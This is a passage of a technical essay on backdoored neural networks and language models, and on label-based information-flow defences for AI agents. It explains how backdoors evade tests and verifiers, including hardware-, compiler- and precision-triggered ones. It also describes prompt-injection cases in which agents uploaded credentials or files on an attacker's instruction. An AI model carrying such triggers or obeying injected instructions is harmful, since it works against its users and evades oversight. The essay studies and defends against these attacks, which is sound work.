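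This second result has limited relevance to noninterference testing. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the result covers only single-layer networks with weights from a known random distribution. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) add that in the main version of the construction, someone without the key can efficiently find more powerful manipulations than the key provides. A tester looking for small changes that flip the answer could therefore find some, but would also find them in clean networks.

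Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, extended undetectability with disclosed weights to networks from any training method. They need one-way functions and two further assumptions:

- Indistinguishability obfuscation exists. This is a way to scramble programs so that, if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, no efficient method can tell which of them a scrambled version came from.
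- Honest suppliers scramble their networks in this way too, for example to protect trade secrets.

For language models, they also assume a way to hide a secret message in ordinary-looking text. In their example, a word's correct spelling stands for 0 and a common misspelling stands for 1, so the trigger is a pattern of spelling mistakes spread through the prompt.

The theorem implies that an efficient verifier that never proves a false statement can almost never clear a scrambled network, even if the supplier is honest. Such a verifier could never clear a backdoored network, because the policy is false there. If it could clear 1% of honest scrambled networks, each success would identify an honest network, and by the theorem no efficient method can do that.

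A buyer can avoid this by refusing scrambled networks. They are probably easy to recognise, since the method turns the network into a logic circuit, scrambles the circuit and turns it back. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues describe this type of obfuscation as still far from practical. The theorem doesn't cover ordinary open-weight models.

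Earlier work cited in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) offers a more practical result for language models. It describes backdoors in transformers, the standard design for language models, that no efficient adversary can trigger, even with access to the weights. The weights may still reveal that a backdoor is present, but the backdoor would pass a noninterference test because the test can detect a backdoor only by activating it.

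### Backdoors that make outputs match

The formula from the first section fails only when two inputs agree on P and their outputs differ. Bogdanov and colleagues plant a backdoor that gives the supplier pairs of very different inputs whose outputs are almost identical. A network with this backdoor passes the test, because the policy doesn't compare inputs that differ in the permitted part and requires the outputs to match when inputs differ only in the untrusted part.

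Such a match can do harm when a system relies on differences between embeddings. Suppose a camera raises an alarm whenever the embedding of its picture changes noticeably. The supplier could alter the scene while keeping the embedding almost the same, and the alarm would not go off.

The result applies to networks that meet three constraints:

- The first layer is a fixed table of random numbers drawn from a bell curve. It compresses n input numbers into a smaller number m, and training never changes it.
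- The remaining layers roughly preserve distances, so a small change in what they receive can't become a huge change in the output, or the other way round.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

The supplier gets a secret pattern along with the network. Adding the pattern to any input barely changes the output. Under standard assumptions about lattice problems, nobody without the pattern can efficiently find even one pair of inputs whose outputs are nearly as close. This part of the proof depends on the second constraint, which ensures that any such pair comes from the first layer, where the cryptographic argument applies.

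Bogdanov and colleagues use the total variation distance between honest and backdoored networks, including all their weights, to measure how well the backdoor is hidden. This distance is the largest possible gap between the probability that a test flags a backdoored network and the probability that it flags an honest one. They prove that, when n inputs are compressed to m numbers, the distance is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For a million inputs compressed to a thousand numbers, √(m/n) is about 0.03, so a test that flags 5% of honest networks would flag at most about 8% of backdoored ones.

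The bound holds even for testers with unlimited computing power, while the earlier theorems cover only efficient ones. However, the gap here is small but not negligible, and Bogdanov and colleagues describe an efficient test that achieves a gap of about √(m/n).

Even unlimited computing power doesn't help a tester tell a backdoored network from an honest one. The tester could try every pattern and find the secret one, but honest networks have such patterns too, because compressing many numbers into few maps some very different inputs to nearly the same values. Honest networks would therefore also violate the opposite policy to noninterference, that very different inputs must give different outputs. The backdoored network differs mainly in that its supplier knows a pattern, which no test of the network can detect. Once somebody reveals the pattern, two queries are enough to confirm it. Bogdanov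 and colleagues suggest that an honest developer could use this to prove ownership of a model.

Bogdanov and colleagues tried the method on Fashion-MNIST, which contains 70,000 small pictures of clothing. Their network turned each picture into an embedding, and a simple classifier could name the type of clothing from the embedding with about 89% accuracy. Adding the secret pattern to a picture of an ankle boot visibly changed the picture, but the new embedding was much closer to the original one than the embedding of another ankle boot was. The network compressed 784 pixels to 256 numbers, so √(m/n) is 0.57, and the bound guarantees very little at this size. They leave the exact distance for particular networks to future work.

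In a separate experiment, they compared the secret pattern with patterns found by three search methods, using a single layer that compressed 100 numbers to 20. The secret pattern changed the layer's output by 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the best pattern from the searches changed it by 0.09. This advantage is larger than the theorem promises, but the statistical guarantee no longer applies when the change is this small. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that the backdoor is still hidden from efficient tests, but they haven't proved it.

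The constraints exclude most networks that people download. An ordinary classifier violates the second constraint because it ends by compressing its internal values into a few scores. This is why the demonstration used embeddings. Developers normally train a language model's first layer, which violates the first constraint.

### Triggers that are not in the input

The noninterference formula treats the network as a function of its input x. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) argues that a real model is a family of slightly different functions, one for each type of hardware. The rounding differences that make answers vary at temperature zero also occur between processors. These differences are normally tiny, but an attacker can train or adjust a model so that they determine what it does.

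*Weight2Shell*, which the security company CertiK published in November 2026, gives a clear demonstration. CertiK's researchers typed "hello Mr Andersen" into Codex, a coding agent that had permission to run commands. The agent opened the Calculator program when its language model ran on a Mac, but only replied politely when the model ran on an NVIDIA A100 processor. The weight files were identical, and the model contained no check for the device's name.

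In *FloatDoor*, Loose, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor of this kind that doesn't depend on the prompt. Given identical prompts, their version of Qwen3-4B, a small language model, was three times as likely to write vulnerable code on the target platform as elsewhere. Its scores on two general benchmarks were similar across platforms. The attacker has to know which platform the victim will use and have access to one like it.

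Möller and colleagues' own, narrower attack makes an image classifier give different labels to a chosen picture on two different NVIDIA processors. It succeeded in at least 94% of attempts for nearly every pair of processors, and the altered networks typically kept 99.8% of their original performance. But it worked only for pictures the attacker had selected in advance and became ineffective with more than about four of them.

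A paired run on one machine misses all of these backdoors, because the trigger is present in both runs or absent from both. The proofs by Duque Antón and colleagues similarly missed Trojans that react to the current input.

A backdoored model can pass even when the test runs on the platform the backdoor targets. Suppose a bank checks whether its location affects the security of code from Loose and colleagues' model. On the target platform, the model writes more vulnerable code for every location, so the rates of vulnerable code match across locations and the model passes.

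The policy can cover these triggers if the tester adds the environment to the untrusted input. Write N(x, e) for the output on input x in environment e. The policy becomes:

if x and x′ agree on P, then N(x, e) = N(x′, e′) for any two environments e and e′ on the tester's list.

The tester sends the same prompt to several platforms and compares the answers. There are few common platforms, so this is much easier than searching for a trigger phrase. The CertiK agent would fail as soon as the tester tried a prompt that sets it off, and the coding model from Loose and colleagues would fail when the tester compared vulnerability rates. The picture attack would probably pass, because the tester doesn't know which pictures to try.

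The outputs of models without backdoors also vary between machines, so this policy needs a tolerance too. The list of environments is hard to complete, because it covers more than hardware. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) reports that a commercial compiler can turn a harmless model into a backdoored one. An attacker can build the model so that compiling it with an ordinary, non-malicious compiler activates the backdoor. Loose and colleagues cite similar attacks in which quantization or the buyer's own fine-tuning activates it.

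### A proof about a different network

Proofs have the same problem as tests, because existing verifiers are sound only for the theoretical network, which computes with exact numbers. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) showed that the network a buyer runs can behave completely differently.

They altered a network that reads handwritten digits so that its behaviour depends on numerical precision, meaning how many bits the computer uses for each number. With 64-bit numbers, one version read 98.11% of the test digits correctly. With 32-bit numbers, the same weights read 0.11% correctly. Another version reacted to the order in which the computer adds numbers. Its accuracy depended on the software, the processor and even the number of pictures in a batch:

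| Software and processor | One picture at a time | Ten pictures at a time |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, ordinary processor | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| PyTorch, graphics processor | 0.11% | 98.11% |
| Flux, ordinary processor | 98.11% | 0.11% |
| Flux, graphics processor | 0.11% | 98.11% |

Szász and colleagues used eight verifiers, in ten configurations, to check whether small changes to a picture could change the label their networks gave it. No configuration detected the backdoor that depended on precision. All ten detected the one in the table, because their calculations happened to allow for the harmful result. Only four detected a harder version, and none detected the hardest, although that one didn't activate in any of the eight environments in the table.

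These verifiers check robustness, and the study didn't include newer tools that compare pairs of runs, such as TwoSafe. Joining two copies of the network doesn't remove the problem if the tool analyses both in exact arithmetic, because a backdoor that only rounding can activate stays off in both, and the proof succeeds.

An accuracy test on the deployment machine would have exposed these networks immediately. But Szász and colleagues' method can make the environment activate any behaviour, so an attacker could use the method to activate an ordinary backdoor that also needs a trigger in the input. The deployed network would then look accurate, and the proof would still describe a network without the backdoor.

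A verifier's result would hold for the deployed model if the verifier reproduced that model's arithmetic exactly, including the precision, the rounding rules and the order of every addition. That is possible only if the deployment always computes in the same way, and on most servers the order of additions changes with the load. Otherwise, the verifier has to allow for every possible order. Szász and colleagues suspect that this is computationally hard, and they know of no verifier that does it. Another option is to run the model in fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a set number of digits and has rounding errors that a verifier can bound.

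### How much the worst cases matter

Goldwasser and colleagues show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an undetectable backdoor exists for each classifier. Their conclusion that detection is impossible holds for any method that has to catch every backdoor, but the theorem doesn't show that real attackers use undetectable ones. Many known backdoors, such as the bright pixel in *BadNets*, are much cruder, and existing detectors catch a good share of them.

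How reassuring this is depends on the attacker. An attacker who can only add poisoned examples to the training data has little control over the resulting weights, and Goldwasser and colleagues doubt that poisoning alone could produce a backdoor that is undetectable from the weights. A test that catches crude backdoors is useful against this attacker, even if the supplier is honest and doesn't know about the poisoning. A malicious supplier, however, controls the whole network and can read about the test before choosing a backdoor. Detection rates from experiments on crude backdoors are therefore very weak evidence of how well the test would work against that supplier.

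The theorems undermine a pass on a large input, such as free text or a photograph, because a supplier with the right skills could arrange that pass and the buyer would have no way to tell. These results don't weaken the evidence from a violation that a tester finds, and an exhaustive test of a small field is still conclusive for the inputs and the machine that the tester used.

The argument that these are only worst cases is much weaker for triggers in the environment. CertiK and Loose and colleagues demonstrated theirs on working language models, without unproven cryptographic assumptions or an unusual network design. Their attacks depend on a buyer testing the model on one machine and running it on another, which is common because developers often work on smaller machines than those that serve their users.

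## Can noninterference be enforced around a model that cannot be cleared?

A buyer who can't rule out a backdoor can still limit the effects of the model's output, without examining the weights or guessing the trigger. This works best for agents, because ordinary software carries out their tool calls and can block them. The software labels the data that enters the model, gives the model's output the same label, and blocks any protected action that depends on untrusted data.

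This approach is called information-flow control. Its developers aimed it mainly at prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for the agent in a web page or an email. A trigger in an email is much the same problem when seen from outside the model, because in both cases a stranger's text makes the agent do something its user didn't ask for.

### Labels around an agent

The simplest version has two integrity labels, T for trusted data and U for untrusted data. When software combines two pieces of data, the result gets the join of their labels, written ⊔:

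T ⊔ T = T

T ⊔ U = U ⊔ U = U

One untrusted ingredient therefore makes the whole result untrusted. Labels that combine in this orderly way form what mathematicians call a lattice.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a Microsoft system called FIDES that applies these labels to an agent. In its basic form, the method works like this:

1. The software labels every message that enters the conversation, including the results of tool calls.
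2. The conversation's label is the join of the labels of all its messages.
3. The model's reply gets the conversation's label, whatever the reply contains.
4. If the reply requests a consequential tool call, the software makes the call only if the request and its arguments have the label T.
5. The result of the call enters the conversation with its own label, and the process repeats.

Because of the third step, the weights don't matter. Label tracking inside a dense network marks almost everything, and the software assumes this from the start by treating the model as one operation in which any input may affect any output. This assumption already allows for every possible trigger, so a hidden one can't get around it.

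The rule is crude, and a more fine-grained one is hard to find. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that a language model reads its context as one stream of tokens, which may mix information from several sources.

### A bug report with a trigger

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug and deploy the new version. The agent's model has a backdoor that weakens the login check whenever the phrase "Quartz ledger:" appears. An attacker puts the phrase in a public bug report.

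| What enters the conversation | Its label | Conversation's label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's request | T | T |
| The project's own source code | T | T |
| The outside bug report, with the trigger | U | U |
| The model's reply, which requests a deployment | U | U |

The deployment call requires T, so the software blocks it. The software would also block the call if the backdoor had not activated, or if the attacker had controlled the entire reply.

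If the agent reads a harmless report instead, the software still blocks deployment. Changing the report therefore has no effect on what the agent deploys, as noninterference requires. The policy holds because the agent can never deploy anything after reading the report, so it also can't deploy a good fix from an honest model.

The agent might instead save its altered code to a file and leave a later conversation to deploy it. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) closes this route by extending labels to the shell, the command line through which coding agents run programs. Flowsh records which files and network addresses each command opens, joins their labels, and stores the joined label with every file the command changes. A new conversation that reads the altered code inherits the label U. Flowsh also holds file changes in a separate layer until it has checked them, and it checks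 network requests before they leave, since nobody can recall them afterwards.

Two techniques let the agent do more without dropping the policy. FIDES can store the bug report in a variable and show the main model only the variable's name, so the conversation keeps the label T. A second, quarantined model without tool access can then read the report and answer a narrow question, such as whether it concerns the login page. The policy may accept a yes-or-no answer from untrusted text because one bit can't carry a set of instructions. This limit is less reassuring when the model is backdoored, because one bit can be the whole payload, as in the lender's decision to approve or refuse a loan.

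Costa and colleagues also cite a method that identifies which messages influenced a reply and regenerates the reply from those messages alone. If the agent still asks to deploy when the bug report is left out, the new request can be labeled T. This resembles a paired run performed during the attack. The trigger is already in the input, so nobody has to find it first.

### What the LLMbda calculus guarantees

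Garby and colleagues proved a form of noninterference for agents in general. Their LLMbda calculus is a small programming language in which every value carries a label, and programs can prompt a model, start or clear a conversation, and run code the model writes. The computer-checked proof covers every program in the language that makes no explicit exceptions. It does not depend on what the model's replies contain, so it applies to a backdoored model too.

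Because a language model samples its replies, the guarantee compares the probabilities of results. It must also allow for runs that never finish, either because the program loops forever or because a label check stops it. Untrusted data can affect whether a run finishes. For example, a trigger might make the agent attempt a forbidden call, causing the check to end the run.

Suppose a program's trusted result is A or B, with these probabilities:

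| Bug report | A | B | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| With the trigger | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Garby and colleagues call two such rows compatible if some set of probabilities, adding up to at most 1, is at least as large as both rows for every result. Here the larger values are 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. They add up to exactly 1, so the rows are compatible, and the unfinished runs could account for the whole difference between them. If the trigger instead gave A a probability of 0.1 and B 0.8, the larger values would be 0.6 and 0.8, which add up to 1.4, and the program would violate the policy.

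For programs that always finish, compatible rows must be identical. Otherwise, the distance between them is at most the average probability of no result, which is 0.1 in the table. Garby and colleagues first tried a simpler definition that compared only the runs that finish, but it turned out to be wrong.

A trigger can therefore still stop the agent from working. Repeated failures can also leak a secret if the secret affects whether a run stops. Garby and colleagues found this problem in CaMeL, an earlier defence for agents. CaMeL restarts failed runs from a loop outside its label tracking, and each restart can reveal another bit of the secret.

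FIDES gives a weaker guarantee for secrets. It tracks data that the agent copies into a tool call, but not what an observer could infer from the agent's choice of calls. Costa and colleagues consider full noninterference too restrictive here, because it would essentially forbid any tool call that may write public data after one that may have read a secret. A backdoored model could in principle leak a password by encoding it in the order of harmless-looking calls.

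### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts. With GPT-4o as the model, 152 prompt injections succeeded against a basic agent without label checks, and none succeeded against FIDES with its checks on.

The Flowsh test simulates a backdoor more closely. Kim and colleagues assumed that an attacker whose text reaches the model controls everything it writes. A trigger with the worst possible payload would have the same effect. Without any human approvals, Flowsh stopped all 40 attacks in which the text reached a model. In a sandbox that allowed every operation, all 51 such attacks succeeded.

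Agents completed far fewer tasks under enforcement. For FIDES, the last column shows a basic agent without label checks, and for Flowsh it shows the permissive sandbox.

| System and tasks | Completed with checks | Completed without checks |
|---|---|---|
| FIDES, office work | 59.0% | 75.0% |
| FIDES, travel | 41.0% | 70.0% |
| FIDES, banking | 52.5% | 98.8% |
| FIDES, Slack | 47.6% | 93.3% |
| Flowsh, knowledge work | 58.8% | 94.1% |
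| Flowsh, Terminal-Bench (shell tasks) | 61.8% | 77.9% |

Some of these losses are intended. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the policy forbids when the file is untrusted. Other losses came from GPT-4o confusing variable names. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

When a person could approve exceptions, Flowsh's completion rate on knowledge work rose sharply to 88.2%, with 1.2 approval requests per completed task, compared with 6.7 in the permissive sandbox. But the approver in this test never made a mistake. Tasks also took 17% to 34% longer than in the permissive sandbox.

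In this defence, labels determine whether an attack is blocked, so the forty blocked attacks mainly test whether the software has bugs and whether the labels cover every route. The same result would be weak evidence for a defence that relied on recognising attacks. Kim and colleagues wrote the attacks themselves, and other people might find routes they missed.

Garby and colleagues built an agent in their own programming language and ran it on AgentDojo's banking tasks. It resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had told the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, which the attacker had replaced. The agent's plan contained an explicit exception that relabelled the file's contents as trusted, so the payment passed the check. Banning such exceptions blocks this attack, but with one of the models it also cut completed runs from 36 to 30 out of 48.

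### Trusted triggers and permitted outputs

Labels don't stop a trigger that arrives in trusted data. The trigger in *SilentCall* is the system date, which an operator would normally label as trusted. Labelling it untrusted would make every conversation that begins with the date untrusted from the first message. Withholding the date until a task needs it seems better.

A trusted user can also pass on an attacker's text. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an exercise in which a researcher persuaded an employee to paste a prompt into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt included an instruction to upload the employee's cloud credentials, and the agent followed it in 24 of 25 attempts. The attack did not rely on a backdoor, but a trigger phrase would be much easier to hide in such a prompt than a request for credentials.

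The other gap is that an output the policy permits can still contain harmful content. An email policy might require a trusted recipient but let the message depend on untrusted text. A backdoored model could then send the right person a false summary. Flowsh let the agent write untrusted data to its working directory, so a model could leave insecure code there for a developer to use.

Attackers can also steal data through a permitted destination. Anthropic describes a case in which its Cowork agent could contact only approved addresses, including Anthropic's own. A malicious file contained the key to an attacker's Anthropic account, and the agent used it to upload the user's files to that account.

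Enforcing noninterference does almost nothing to protect a plain classifier. The lender's network outputs only a decision, which has to depend on an application that a stranger wrote. Blocking every decision that depends on the application would stop the lending, and allowing them all would let the backdoor work.

### Third-party weights are an untrusted input

A model's reply depends on its weights w as well as its input x. The rule for combining labels therefore gives

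label of the reply = label of x ⊔ label of w.

Costa et al. and Kim et al. assume that the model is trusted, so the label of its weights w is T (trusted) and has no effect on the join. But if the weights come from a supplier the buyer can't vouch for, their label should be U (untrusted). Every reply is then untrusted, even if the agent has read only its owner's instructions, and the software never allows a deployment.

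These systems were built to test whether a stranger's bug report can influence a deployment, and the neutral label is correct for that purpose. Both runs in a comparison use the same weights, so the weights can't explain a difference between them. To test whether the supplier can influence the deployment, the buyer would have to compare runs with different weights. Every useful model would fail that test, because its behavior depends on its weights.

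*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial solution. It leaves the model out of the trusted computing base, the set of components that must work correctly for the guarantees to hold. The model cannot forge an approval, however badly it behaves. But the operator chooses the conversation's starting label, and after that only data from tools can lower it. A backdoored model that has read only trusted data can therefore still make calls that require trusted data. An operator could prevent this by starting every conversation as untrusted, but that would block every such call from the outset.

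The change weakens confidentiality much less than integrity. A confidentiality label records who may read data, and public weights contain none of the buyer's secrets, so they add no restriction. The software can still track a password through an untrusted model and refuse to send it to anyone who isn't allowed to read it. This would stop the credential theft in *SilentCall*, even though its trigger is a trusted date. Garby and colleagues also proved that exceptions for untrusted data can't weaken their guarantee for secrets.

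Flowsh normally permits a network request if the conversation is trusted or if the recipient may read the data. Kim and colleagues suggest dropping the first condition to guard against risks from the model itself, including backdoors. Labelling the weights untrusted would have the same effect, because no conversation would then count as trusted. Kim and colleagues expect the stricter policy to require more approvals and reduce the number of tasks completed, but they didn't test it.

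Without approvals, Flowsh completed all nine knowledge-work runs that used only public data and all 15 that used trusted confidential data, but only six of the 27 that mixed untrusted and confidential data. Untrusted weights would move the 15 runs into the mixed group. If they then succeeded at that group's rate, the overall completion rate would fall from 59% to roughly 36%.

A buyer could justify a trusted label with good evidence of where the weights came from. *AI Integrity* (2026) recommends checking the running weights against a reference hash, a short fingerprint of a file, and recording the weights, data and random seeds at each step of training. A matching hash shows that nobody swapped the weights after the supplier published them, but not that the supplier was honest. The training record would be better evidence, but it is hard to audit because repeating the training doesn't give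 exactly the same result. People who download a finished model usually don't have this record.

### The cost of approving exceptions

If every reply is untrusted, the agent can take a protected action only through an exception, usually an approval by a person or a second program. Such an exception is declassification applied to untrusted data. *PerMIT* (2026), a design for protecting agents' long-term memory, requires the user to authorise the exact value that a sensitive action will use. In the system Kravchenko and colleagues describe, an approval covers one exact call and leaves all labels unchanged, so the model can't reuse the approval for something else.

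Kanniwadi and Myers proved that a weaker guarantee holds for programs with exceptions. If such a program passes their checks, an attacker can achieve no more than someone who interacts with it only at those exceptions, so a reviewer can concentrate on them. With untrusted weights, though, the exceptions include every protected action the agent takes. The approver has to judge whether this particular code is safe to deploy, even though noninterference was attractive because it avoided such judgements.

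People make approval decisions badly when there are many of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers used the agent, and the company replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of requests.

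An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so adding the human check would have raised the total to just 89.6%. Anthropic sells the classifier as part of its product, and the testers might have been more careful if they had been working on their own projects. But a subtle flaw planted in a long program would be harder to notice than a clearly dangerous command.

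The automatic check adds computation to every tool call, and it makes mistakes. Even after Anthropic strengthened the classifier, it missed 7% of a set of attacks designed by the safety company Apollo Research. If the checker is a language model, its weights could also hide a backdoor, which a backdoored agent could trigger by writing a certain phrase, especially if both models came from one supplier. Choosing a checker from a different supplier makes this harder, because the attacker would have to tamper with both models. A fixed rule, such as a list of permitted payees, has no weights to tamper with but covers only actions that somebody anticipated.

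Better planning can reduce the number of human approvals an agent needs. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) presents Prudentia, an agent that takes the security policy into account when it plans. It completed more tasks with less human oversight than earlier systems that enforced the same policies without telling the agent about them. An agent can plan to leave an untrusted document unopened, but if its own weights are untrusted, it has to use them anyway.
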